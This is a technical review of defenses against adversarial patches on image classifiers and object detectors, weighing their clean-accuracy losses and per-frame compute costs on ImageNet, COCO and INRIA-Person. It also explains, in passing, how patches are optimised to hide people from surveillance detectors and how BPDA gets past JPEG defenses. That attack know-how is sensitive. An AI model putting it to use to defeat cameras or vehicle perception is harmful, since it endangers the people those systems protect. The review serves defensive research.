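# Clean-accuracy and compute costs of adversarial patch defenses

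## What does a patch defense cost when nobody is attacking?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a computer-vision model fail. The attacker usually prints the pattern on a sticker, placard or T-shirt and puts it where a camera will see it. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2017. Even when no patch is present, most of them cause the model to make more mistakes on ordinary images, need more computation per image, or both. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers about 2.6 million frames a day, and a defense that is always on has to process every one.

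### Patches against classifiers and detectors

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled the picture a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, whereas a patch changes a few pixels by as much as the attacker likes.

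To make one, Brown and colleagues paste a pattern p into a random training image x, at a random location l and after a random transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale. They then adjust the pixels of p by gradient descent so as to raise the classifier's probability for a target class ŷ. The finished patch maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where A is the pasting operation and E the average over images, locations and transformations. Because of the averaging, the patch works against backgrounds that the attacker has never seen, and anyone can download it and print it.

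An image classifier returns one probability per class for the whole image and predicts the most probable class. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. YOLOv2, a fast detector that runs the network once per image, divides the image into a grid and proposes five candidate boxes per cell. A 416×416-pixel image has 13×13 cells and therefore 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a score for every class. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes candidates that have low confidence or overlap too much with a higher-confidence box.

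A classifier always returns a label, so an attacker can only change which one, but a detector can also return nothing. In a hiding attack, the patch pushes the confidence of the candidate detections around an object below the threshold, so the detector does not report the object. The output is then the same as for an empty scene, which makes this the natural attack on a surveillance camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the appearing attack, in which the patch makes the detector report an object that is not there.

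Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people from YOLOv2 with a printed square about 40 cm on a side, held in front of the body. They also pasted their patches digitally into test photographs and measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found. A patch optimised to lower the objectness score cut recall from 100% to 26.46%. One that lowered only the score for the class "person" left it at 77.58%. Random noise in the same place left 87.14%, so merely covering part of the body accounts for about 13 points of the loss. (The 100% is true by construction: Thys and colleagues took the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the truth.)

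A patch can stop a detector from finding objects it does not touch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can lie anywhere in the image and makes the detector miss every object in it. For patches trained on YOLO, the survey reports that the detector's score fell from 65.70% to 0.02%. Brown and colleagues had been too optimistic in expecting a detector to report a toaster where the toaster patch lay and to treat the rest of the image normally.

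What a defense has to withstand depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. For classifiers, *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the most common threat model, a single square patch that covers at most 2% of the pixels, can be anywhere in the image and can contain anything. On a 224×224 image, a patch of that size is about 32×32 pixels. The attacker can turn the image x into any r·x + (1 − r)·x′, where r is a grid with zeros inside the patch and ones elsewhere, x′ can be any image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel.

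A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the attack with knowledge of the defense, which makes it the harder test. For driving, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker to stick, project or place patterns in the scene but not to tamper with the digital video stream.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images or frames on which the attack achieves its goal, which papers define differently. Wu and colleagues count the attack as successful on a frame if no predicted box overlaps the object, if the class is wrong, or if the box fits badly. Their ASR is therefore at least as high as it would be if they counted only vanished objects.

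### The test sets

Four collections of images supply most of the figures on cost.

- ImageNet is the standard test for classifiers. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe a benchmark of millions of images in hundreds of object categories; work on patch defenses generally uses the version with 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images.
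- COCO is the standard test for detectors. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and labelled 2.5 million objects of 91 types in them.
- INRIA-Person holds pictures of pedestrians, and dbcollection's *INRIA Pedestrian*, an entry in a catalogue of datasets, lists 614 examples for training and 288 for testing.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 images of single road signs in 43 classes.

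Small differences are less reliable on small test sets. An accuracy of 83.7% on 50,000 ImageNet images has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, so a one-point loss is real. A rate of 90% on 288 INRIA-Person examples has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Running the defended and undefended models on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but a one-point difference may still be chance.

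### Four kinds of defense

Some defenses search the image for a suspicious region and blank it out or repaint it before the main model runs. Purification smooths, compresses or regenerates the whole image in the hope that the patch loses its effect and the real objects remain recognizable. Certified defenses combine many predictions, each based on only part of the image, so that a patch of limited size can corrupt only some of them. Adversarial training adds patches to the training images so that the model learns to give the right answer despite them.

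Certified defenses can prove, for a given image, that no patch within the stated size and number changes the result, whatever the attacker knows. The other three kinds are empirical defenses, meaning that their protection has been measured against particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. Covering and purifying overlap somewhat, since a filter that smooths only the areas with strong texture does some of each.

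All four kinds of defense can reduce accuracy on clean images, for different reasons. A patch finder sometimes covers a harmless region. Smoothing removes detail that the model used. Partial predictions use less information than a prediction from the whole image, and a network trained on patched images may be somewhat worse on clean ones.

### The three costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a model gets right. A defense's clean-accuracy drop is the undefended model's clean accuracy minus the defended model's, in percentage points. If a defense lowers a classifier's clean accuracy from 80% to 77%, the drop is 3 points.

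For detectors, average precision (AP) replaces accuracy. To compute it, the detector's boxes are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. At each step, precision is the share of accepted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, so missed objects and false detections both lower it. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes.

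A patch defense also adds to the time and memory needed to process each image. Latency is the time from receiving an image to giving the result, and throughput is the number of images processed per second. Relative overhead is the defended model's time per image divided by the undefended model's time on the same hardware. A relative overhead of 1 means no slowdown, and 10 means that every image takes ten times as long. Wu and colleagues report all their timings as multiples of the undefended detector's latency because this ratio varies less between devices than milliseconds do. It still varies somewhat, since a GPU and a CPU speed up different operations.

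The third cost is training, which takes extra computing time, extra data and the labour of making attacks to train against. The operator trains once per model rather than once per frame, and again whenever the model changes. This cost can be modest. For example, Wu and colleagues trained the networks behind their defense in about 10 hours on one GPU.

Two undefended models, ViT-B and YOLO-small, are good baselines for measuring how a defense affects clean accuracy and compute. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a classifier that splits the image into small squares and relates each one to all the others. YOLO-small is a compact object detector from the YOLO family.

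| | ViT-B | YOLO-small |
|---|---|---|
| Task and test set | classification, ImageNet | detection, COCO |
| Input size | 224×224 | 640×640 |
| Hardware | RTX A4000, a workstation GPU | Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer |
| Clean performance | 83.7% accuracy | 56.2% mAP, counting boxes that overlap the object by half |
| Throughput | 191.7 images/s | 66.9 frames/s |
| Time per image, from throughput | 5.2 ms | 14.9 ms |
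| Source | Xiang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |

Comparing the two columns is not very informative, because they differ in task, hardware and image size. Each column is useful as the denominator for defenses tested on the same machine.

### A model of the time per image

A forward pass is one run of the neural network on one image. To a first approximation,

time per image = preprocessing time + number of forward passes × time per pass.

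Covering and purification mostly add preprocessing. Certified defenses mostly increase the number of passes through the network, because each partial prediction may need its own pass. Adversarial training changes neither, and Wu and colleagues confirm that it adds no latency.

YOLO-small takes 14.9 ms per pass on the Jetson. If a patch finder needs 5 ms and the detector then runs once, the total is 19.9 ms, or about 50 frames per second, and the relative overhead is 1.33. If a defense has no preprocessing but runs the detector eleven times on each frame, the total is 164 ms, or 6.1 frames per second, and the overhead is 11. Wu and colleagues measured 185 ms, or 5.4 frames per second, for a similar system that runs ten randomly varied detectors alongside the original. The extra time comes from generating the varied detectors and merging their results. The simple model comes within about 12%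 of the measured time, which is accurate enough to tell a fast defense from a slow one.

Multiplying the number of passes by the time for one pass can overstate a defense's compute time for two reasons. First, a GPU can process several images together in a batch, which is often faster than processing them one at a time. ViT-B takes 7.5 ms for a single image, so 32 passes in sequence would take 240 ms, but at the throughput Xiang and colleagues measured for batches of 32, the same work takes about 160 ms. Second, a defense may compute the early layers once and repeat only the late ones, so each repeat is only a fraction of a full pass.

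Memory use does not follow this formula. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defense uses less memory if it classifies altered copies of an image one by one instead of loading them as a batch. Batching is faster but takes more memory, so a paper that reports only speed or only memory gives an incomplete picture of the compute a defense needs.

### How the measurement changes the figure

A model with higher throughput can still take longer to process a single image. On the A4000, Xiang and colleagues measured 295.5 images per second for ResNet-50, an older convolutional classifier, and 191.7 for ViT-B, a 54% advantage for ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 takes 11.8 ms to process a single image, 57% longer than ViT-B's 7.5 ms, even though it performs less than a quarter as many arithmetic operations. This is probably because ResNet-50 has many more layers, which must run one after another and leave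 much of the GPU idle when there is only one image to process. Throughput matters more for a company sorting stored video, while latency matters more for a vehicle that has to brake.

Batch size accounts for much of this gap, and it also affects relative overhead. ViT-B processes 113.4 images per second one at a time and 190.6 in batches of four, and larger batches add little. PatchCleanser, a certified defense that classifies many masked copies of every image, processes 2.0 to 2.1 images per second at any batch size, presumably because the copies of a single image already fill the GPU. Its relative overhead is therefore about 57 with a batch of one and about 91 with a batch of four. The lower figure is closer to the situation of a single camera, which delivers frames one at a time, so published overheads based on throughput may overstate the slowdown there.

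A defense's measured running time partly reflects the programming effort behind it, and where the code runs can matter more than which operation it performs. In Wu and colleagues' test, JPEG compression, an old and simple operation, raised the time per frame to 6.7 times that of the undefended detector because the encoding ran on the CPU. A GPU implementation might be much faster. The same group did not time another defense because it existed only in MATLAB, which would have made the comparison unfair.

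The compute a defense needs grows with image resolution. A 640×640 image has 8.2 times as many pixels as a 224×224 image, and a convolutional network's compute grows roughly in proportion. A vision transformer's compute can grow faster. ViT-B cuts a 224×224 image into 196 squares and compares each with every other, which makes 19,110 pairs. Doubling the width and height gives 784 squares and 306,936 pairs, sixteen times as many, although the compute for other parts of the network grows only fourfold. Zheng and colleagues store their test images at 416×416, with fewer than half the pixels of Wu and colleagues' frames, so timings from the two studies should not be ranked together.

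The running time of some defenses also depends on the image. Wu and colleagues offer an on-demand mode that takes 1.03 times the undefended time when nothing looks suspicious and 5.08 times on average under attack. The time can also vary for mask-based defenses such as PatchCleanser, which first classifies the image once under each mask and stops if all the predictions agree. Each prediction that differs from the majority can trigger another full round of masks. With 36 masks, an easy image takes 36 passes, and the worst case takes 36 × 36 = 1,296. The average over clean test images is a fair guide to electricity use, but a system with a deadline also has to allow for the slow images, some of which will be ordinary pictures with one object half hidden behind another.

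Very small differences in speed are not meaningful. Wu and colleagues measured the idle on-demand mode at 68.7 frames per second and the bare detector at 66.9, even though their own breakdown shows that the on-demand mode does 3% more work.

PatchCleanser's original publication reports slightly higher accuracies than Xiang and colleagues found when they reran it. They attribute the difference to pretraining, since the original also used the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. Comparing the original figures with those of an undefended model trained without this extra data therefore understates how much the defense reduces clean accuracy.

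The choice of undefended model as the baseline matters at least as much. One of Xiang and colleagues' fast defenses reaches 78.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet with an altered version of ViT-B. Without the defense, the altered network reaches 79.4% and the ordinary ViT-B reaches 83.7%. The defense therefore lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 or 5.4 points, depending on the baseline. The 5.4-point figure is fairer because it is what an operator who would otherwise run the ordinary network gives up.

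A detector's score depends on how closely its predicted boxes must match the true ones. This is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common form of average precision (AP) accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The main COCO score averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which favours detectors that place their boxes more exactly, as Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* user guide (2024) explains. YOLO-small scores 56.2% by the first measure and 37.1% by the second. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a smoothing filter lowered the clean score by 9.0 points by the first measure and 7.0 by the second, though the second loss is a larger share of the starting score (19% against 16%).

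A defense that smooths or covers small textured regions might mostly harm the detection of small objects, such as distant pedestrians or signs, while barely changing the score averaged over all objects. The COCO metrics tabulated in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* include separate scores for small objects, defined as those with an area under 32×32 pixels. Zheng and colleagues report AP only for the class "person", which suits surveillance but doesn't measure the effect on cars or traffic lights.

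### Running a certified defense and computing its certificates

A certified defense has an inference procedure, which takes an image and returns a label, and a certification procedure, which takes an image and its correct label and checks whether any patch within the threat model could change the returned label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which certification shows that no such patch can change the label. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If it is 61.6% for patches of up to 2% of the pixels, no attacker restricted to such patches can push accuracy on that test set below 61.6%. Certified robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because images misclassified without a patch do not count towards it.

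Certifying an image usually takes far more computation than predicting its label. PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs to check, counting each mask paired with itself, while an ordinary prediction takes 36 passes when all the masks agree. A deployed camera runs only inference, because certification requires the correct label and nobody supplies one for a live frame. For the same reason, the operator knows only what share of similar images were certified in testing, not whether the current frame would be.

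## What does it cost to find a patch and cover it?

The most direct defense uses a locator, usually a neural network, to mark the pixels that look like part of a patch. The defense then overwrites those pixels, usually with black, and runs the ordinary detector on the altered image. If x is the original image and M is a grid with ones at the marked pixels and zeros elsewhere, the detector receives x · (1 − M) when the fill is black. The detector's weights stay the same, so an operator can put one locator in front of many models.

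The locator accounts for nearly all the added time per frame, because filling a region with a constant takes almost none. Clean accuracy falls when the locator marks a patch in an image that has none. Blacking out empty pavement rarely harms a pedestrian detector, and Thys and colleagues' test with random noise suggests that blacking out part of a person often has little effect. But blacking out the whole of a distant pedestrian removes that person from the output.

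### Locators trained on example patches

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC, which locates patches with a U-Net, a convolutional network that here estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. SAC marks every pixel above 0.5, and the marked pixels form a mask. An attacker who knows the defense can design a patch that the U-Net marks only in part, so a second step, shape completion, fills in the gaps. It compares the mask with squares of a few set sizes at every possible position, from 25 to 125 pixels on a side for COCO. For a square of side s, it counts the pixels where the mask and the square differ and divides the count by s². If the result is no more than a tolerance γ, SAC covers the whole square. If the patch is a square of one of these sizes and the U-Net's mask is within the tolerance of the true mask, SAC is certain to cover the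 whole patch.

Counting the marked pixels in every square separately would be slow, so SAC first builds a table of running totals. Each entry holds the number of marked pixels above and to the left of a point. The count inside any square can be computed from four entries, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

Shape completion can also enlarge a false alarm. SAC first lets a square disagree with the mask on a share γ = 0.1 of its pixels and, if no square qualifies, raises γ in steps to about 0.994. Suppose the U-Net marks a single 2×2 block on a clean image. A 25×25 square around that block disagrees with the mask at 621 of its 625 pixels, a share of 0.9936, so it qualifies at the last step. Every 25×25 square that contains the block qualifies too, so SAC blacks out a 48×48 area, or 2,304 pixels, because of four wrongly marked ones.

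The U-Net seldom marks anything on a clean image. Liu and colleagues tried 48 settings of the tolerance schedule on 200 aerial photographs from the xView dataset. Clean mAP was 23.0% or 23.1% with every setting, while mAP under attack with 50-pixel patches varied from 12.7% to 19.2%. They had also trained the U-Net to leave clean images unmarked by replacing about 30% of the patched training images with their clean originals. Training for COCO took about three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti and another eight hours on ten of them. SAC needs little compute at run time, and Zheng and colleagues found it the fastest of the nine empirical defenses they timed.

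*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) trains the detector itself to find patches. Its model, Ad-YOLO, is YOLOv2 with one more class, "patch", in the last layer. With the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC, an older detection benchmark, YOLOv2 returns 25 numbers for each candidate box, and Ad-YOLO returns 26. The earlier layers keep their size, which supports Ji and colleagues' description of the added inference time as negligible. Ad-YOLO learns from patched training images to report both the person and the patch, but in its original form it does not cover the patch. Training took four days on four V100 GPUs.

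Zheng and colleagues instead used Ad-YOLO as a separate patch locator in front of an unmodified detector. They turned its patch boxes into a mask and filled in the masked areas. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but each frame had to pass through two detectors, which takes more time. Replacing the original detector with Ad-YOLO avoids the second pass but can lower clean accuracy.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate patch detector, a small YOLO model called YOLOv5s trained to report "patch" as its only class. Its main targets are naturalistic patches, which attackers design to look like a dog or a flower so that people do not notice them. The training procedure sharpens each image so that the surroundings have as much fine detail as the patch, and it penalises the network if its internal features differ between the sharpened and original versions. At run time, a filter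 uses a Fourier transform to find regions rich in coarse natural detail and blurs them slightly, which makes the patch stand out.

The run-time filter adds work to every frame but barely improves detection. On Wu, Wang and colleagues' mixed test set, AP for finding patches was 91.9% without it and 92.2% with it, so an operator who needs faster processing could leave it out. Using a smaller network is riskier, since the full method reached 81.8% with YOLOv3 but only 64.0% with YOLOv3-tiny, according to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024).

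A locator of this kind roughly doubles the time per frame if it is as large as the detector it protects. On the Jetson, where YOLO-small takes 14.9 ms, adding a second network of that size would bring the total to about 30 ms, or 34 frames per second. That is just fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second, and it leaves almost no time for the filter or other tasks. But the protection can be large. In the supplement's test, blacking out the boxes NAPGuard found raised YOLOv5's AP under one strong attack from 1.2% to 78.9%.

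### Locators that need no example patches

A locator trained on examples may fail on a patch unlike any of them. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires no training and instead relies on two general properties of patches. First, a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD slides a window over the image and computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, which measures how much the content of one region reveals about the next. Second, a patch usually comes from a different source than the rest of the image, so its image quality differs. PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes, since regions of different quality change by different amounts.

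PAD adds the two heat maps with equal weight, keeps the hottest 20% of the pixels, and erases thin or isolated spots. The Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network, outlines every region in the picture. PAD then blacks out each region that lies more than half inside the remaining hot area.

The 20% rule is relative, so about 34,600 pixels pass it in any 416×416 image, even a clean one. Clean accuracy then depends on the clean-up step, which at this image size removes any hot area too narrow to hold a square of about 16×16 pixels. Jing and colleagues report that the hot pixels in clean images are usually scattered and disappear at this stage. But in tests with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues saw PAD black out people as if they were patches.

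PAD is also very slow. Jing and colleagues give no run time, but Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second captures 900 frames. Part of the delay comes from the released code, which Jing says in PAD's online repository lacks parallel acceleration. Even if PAD ran a hundred times faster, each image would take 0.3 seconds, during which the camera would capture nine frames.

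NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) as a real-time defense against both hiding and appearing attacks, and tested it with six detectors. According to Zheng and colleagues, NutNet splits the image into pieces and deliberately trains the autoencoder to rebuild only clean content. The autoencoder rebuilds patches poorly, and NutNet masks the places where the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. This takes one pass through the autoencoder and no large segmentation model. However, the autoencoder may also rebuild an unusual but harmless texture poorly, in which case NutNet covers that too.

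Z-Mask, which Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues published in 2023, looks for the patch in the protected network's internal features instead of the image. A patch works by driving some of these features to extreme values. Z-Mask compares each activation a with its normal behaviour on clean images by computing the z-score

z = (a − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It then masks the pixels behind the features with abnormally high scores. Because the mask goes onto the input image, the layers that supplied the features have to run again on the masked copy. The total is therefore more than one pass but, if Z-Mask reads only the early layers, less than two.

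In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Z-Mask lowered clean person AP by 1.7 points on average. They calibrated it on the INRIA-Person and COCO test sets and drew their test images from the same sets, so the loss might be larger on images from an unfamiliar camera.

The newest of these locators, SATED, analyzes far more of the scene and needs far more computation. As described in *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it gives the image and a written description of adversarial patches to Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts pictures. The model lists suspicious regions, then rules out those that fit the scene, such as a poster in a shop window, and confirms those that don't, such as a dog-shaped print floating over a pedestrian. The second version of the Segment Anything Model outlines the confirmed regions, and an image generator repaints them. SATED needs no training,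 and the experiments used two RTX 3090 GPUs. The paper gives no run time, but a language model that writes out its reasoning for every frame is unlikely to keep up with a live camera.

For image classifiers, *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) suppresses the internal concepts that most influence the prediction, without first locating the patch. This relies on the assumption that a successful patch must be among the strongest influences. With ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the method had higher accuracy than PatchCleanser both on clean images and under attack. But Imagenette's classes are easy to tell apart, so it is a mild test of how much clean accuracy the method loses. On the full ImageNet, the strongest concept may be the one that separates two similar dog breeds, and suppressing it could cause errors on clean images.

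### Small drops in accuracy, many false alarms

Most published drops in clean accuracy are tiny. The figures from 2021 to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they are for older detectors.

| Locator | Year of test | Detector | Clean test images | AP or mAP without | With | Drop (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2021 | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 49.0% | 49.0% | 0.0 | Liu and colleagues |
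| SAC | 2021 | SSD | COCO | 44.5% | 44.4% | 0.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| SAC | 2021 | Faster R-CNN | xView | 27.2% | 27.2% | 0.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Ad-YOLO | 2021 | YOLOv2 | Pascal VOC 2007 | 73.05% | 72.35% | 0.70 | Ji and colleagues |
| Ad-YOLO | 2021 | YOLOv2 | INRIA-Person | 88.13% | 86.91% | 1.22 | Ji and colleagues |
| PAD | 2024 | Faster R-CNN | INRIA-Person | 96.13% | 96.11% | 0.02 | Jing and colleagues |
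| PAD | 2024 | YOLOv3 | INRIA-Person | 96.42% | 96.08% | 0.34 | Jing and colleagues |
| PAD | 2024 | YOLOv5s | INRIA-Person | 95.72% | 96.17% | −0.45 | Jing and colleagues |
| NutNet | 2026 | YOLOv8n | INRIA-Person | 96.4% | 96.8% | −0.4 | *False Positives Matter* |
| NutNet | 2026 | DETR | INRIA-Person | 94.8% | 90.8% | 4.0 | *False Positives Matter* |
| SATED | 2026 | YOLOv8n | INRIA-Person | 96.4% | 96.9% | −0.5 | *False Positives Matter* |
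| SATED | 2026 | DETR | INRIA-Person | 94.8% | 94.5% | 0.3 | *False Positives Matter* |

Several of these differences could be due to chance, since INRIA-Person is small and three of the defended detectors score slightly higher than the undefended ones. Ad-YOLO's 0.70-point drop is an average of larger changes in both directions, such as a 3.2-point fall in AP for chairs and a 3.7-point rise for trains. Ad-YOLO is a newly trained network, so some of the drop may be variation between training runs.

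NutNet's loss of 4.0 points with DETR is too large to dismiss in this way. DETR is a transformer, like ViT-B, and may be more sensitive to holes in the background for that reason. Whatever the reason, the clean accuracy lost by using a locator depends on the detector it is used with, even though the locator covers the same pixels for every detector.

INRIA-Person is also an easy test, because the undefended detectors already find nearly everyone and the score counts only people. *False Positives Matter* therefore also measured which pixels the locators covered. It counted a picture as a false positive if the wrongly covered area was more than a tenth of the correctly covered area. Among pictures with a flower-like patch, 6% were false positives for SAC, 88% for PAD and 99.7% for NutNet. The wrongly covered areas included faces and shop windows.

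These pictures all contained patches, so the rates do not carry over directly to clean images. But they show that a locator can cover much of a scene without lowering AP for people. This may not matter for a camera that only counts pedestrians, and the operator can store the original frame and send the covered copy only to the detector. In a vehicle, the same false alarm might cover a traffic light or a cyclist, so a small drop in clean AP on INRIA-Person is weak evidence that a locator is safe for driving.

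### Setting the alarm threshold

Every locator has at least one threshold that sets how suspicious a region must look before the locator covers it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more patches through.

Suppose a locator gives each person in an image a suspicion score and covers anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for people without a patch or 3 for people with one. The undefended detector finds 90% of the people in clean images, and it never finds a person the locator has covered. If f is the share of people without a patch whose scores exceed the threshold, clean recall is 90% × (1 − f).

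| Threshold | Harmless people covered | Clean recall | Patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 84.0% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 88.0% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 89.4% | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 89.9% | 50.0% |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 recovers 5.4 points of clean recall but misses 24 more of every 100 patches. A better locator would ease this trade-off by separating the scores of patched and unpatched people more widely. If the patched scores had a mean of 5, a threshold of 3 would miss only 2.3% of patches and cover only 0.1% of people without one.

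An attacker can use a natural-looking patch to bring the patched group closer to the clean group. If the patch lowers the patched group's mean from 3 to 1, a threshold of 2.5 misses 93% of patches. Clean recall is still 89.4%, so testing on clean images would not reveal the failure.

SAC loses very little accuracy on clean images partly because its locator rarely flags anything, and a locator that never flagged anything would lose none. Jing and colleagues tested how often SAC and PAD find patches, counting a patch as found if the locator covered at least half of it. SAC found all the noise-like patches, which resemble its training examples, but at most 1.3% of patches on five of the six natural-looking patterns. PAD found between 31% and 81% on the same six patterns.

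In *False Positives Matter*, the locators that found more of the flower-like patches also covered more harmless areas. SAC found 4% of the patches, PAD 55% and NutNet 85%. SATED also found 85%, but with false positives in only 1% of the pictures. This corresponds to moving the scores of patches and harmless areas further apart, and SATED needs a large language model to do it.

A threshold that suits one camera may not suit another. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that local gradient smoothing, an older defense that looks for abrupt changes in brightness, marked large harmless areas in their pictures at its published threshold of 0.1, so they raised it to 0.17. PAD's relative threshold adapts to each picture, so there are always some suspect pixels to clean up. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lists tiny and irregular patches among the cases that existing defenses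 handle poorly. An operator who wants to catch such patches will probably have to accept more false alarms or a slower locator.

### Black, grey or repainted?

Defenses also differ in how much compute they use to cover the patch. Filling the region with a single color takes little, and SAC and PAD use black while NutNet uses grey. Other defenses use more compute to inpaint the region, which replaces it with a plausible continuation of the surrounding picture.

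In the supplement to their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted fills across nine defenses. Black did better than grey, while inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others. Overall, the choice of fill mattered much less than how well the defense located the patch. They conclude that slow, pixel-perfect restoration is unnecessary because the aim is to remove the patch, not recover what was behind it. Detectors also often process areas of constant colour in normal use, because images are padded to a standard size.

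The supplement to *PAD* (2024) supports this. It compares filling the hole with black to an inpainting method that extends the surrounding pixels inward, tested on five detectors and nine patches. Black gave the higher mAP in 38 of the 45 combinations. Its largest lead was 12.1 points, and inpainting's was 5.3.

*False Positives Matter* found the opposite for much stronger inpainting. Replacing SATED's image generator with black filling lowered mAP under attack by 1.5 to 13.3 points, depending on the patch. An older inpainting algorithm did worse than black filling on three of the five patches. The benefit therefore seems to come from a modern generator that can redraw a person's clothing convincingly, and simple inpainting offers no reliable gain.

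That gain applies to attacked images. On a clean frame with no alarm, the generator doesn't run, so it adds no time and doesn't reduce accuracy. But each false alarm triggers it, and a system with a deadline has to reserve time for it on every frame. At NutNet's false alarm rate, it might run almost constantly. For real-time use, filling with black is the better choice unless the generator is fast and false alarms are rare.

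To reduce the damage from covering with less compute, Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks. This would add compute only once, during training, and the time per frame would stay the same.

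## What does it cost to filter or rebuild the whole image?

Purification applies a transformation T to the image x and gives the model T(x) instead. In its simplest form, it does not try to locate patches, so every frame loses some detail the model relies on, including the great majority that contain no patch.

This loss depends little on how much computation T needs. JPEG compression is among the least computationally demanding transformations, yet on ImageNet it lowers clean accuracy about as much as a diffusion model that takes more than eight seconds per image. The loss depends more on how much of the image T changes, so most newer purifiers examine the whole image but alter only the suspicious parts.

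### JPEG compression

JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution and splits each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The encoder then divides each pattern's strength by a constant and rounds to a whole number, which sets many of the fine patterns to zero. Lower quality settings use larger constants. Patches tend to contain much fine detail, so compression weakens them, but it also removes fur, lettering and distant objects.

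*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) measured this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, an older convolutional classifier. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defense. The table includes the paper's own method, LGS, at two strengths (λ).

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Drop (points) | With a 2% patch | With a 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
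| None | 75.61% | – | 11.00% | 0.78% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.35% | 1.26 | 18.14% | 2.06% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.20% | 4.41 | 37.10% | 12.73% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.51% | 8.10 | 52.84% | 37.19% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.25% | 15.36 | 53.10% | 43.59% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72% | 2.89 | 67.68% | 55.67% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 4.56 | 70.90% | 69.37% |

Light compression reduces clean accuracy only slightly, but it also provides little protection. Lowering the quality from 20 to 10 reduces clean accuracy by 7.3 points and raises accuracy under attack with the smaller patch by 0.3 points.

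An attacker who knows about the compression can undo most of the benefit. The rounding step in JPEG has no useful gradient, so the attacker runs the compression normally but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged. With this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), Naseer and colleagues' attack succeeded on 73.3% of 1,000 images at JPEG quality 30, compared with 88% with no defense. In exchange for that reduction, an operator would lose 5.6 points of accuracy on clean images.

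Newer classifiers still lose clean accuracy when the whole image is filtered. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 77.3% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 83.4% to 77.0% for Swin-V2, a vision transformer.

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger loss. After JPEG compression, Inception-v3 still correctly classified only 48.8% of the images it had got right originally. The compression was probably unusually severe, since Naseer and colleagues kept four fifths of their original accuracy even at quality 10. Testing only those images also exaggerates the loss a little, because it leaves out any errors that compression would have corrected.

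### Local Gradients Smoothing

LGS darkens the parts of the image where brightness changes most abruptly. It first computes the size of the gradient at each pixel from the horizontal and vertical differences,

|∇x| = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²),

and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 within the image:

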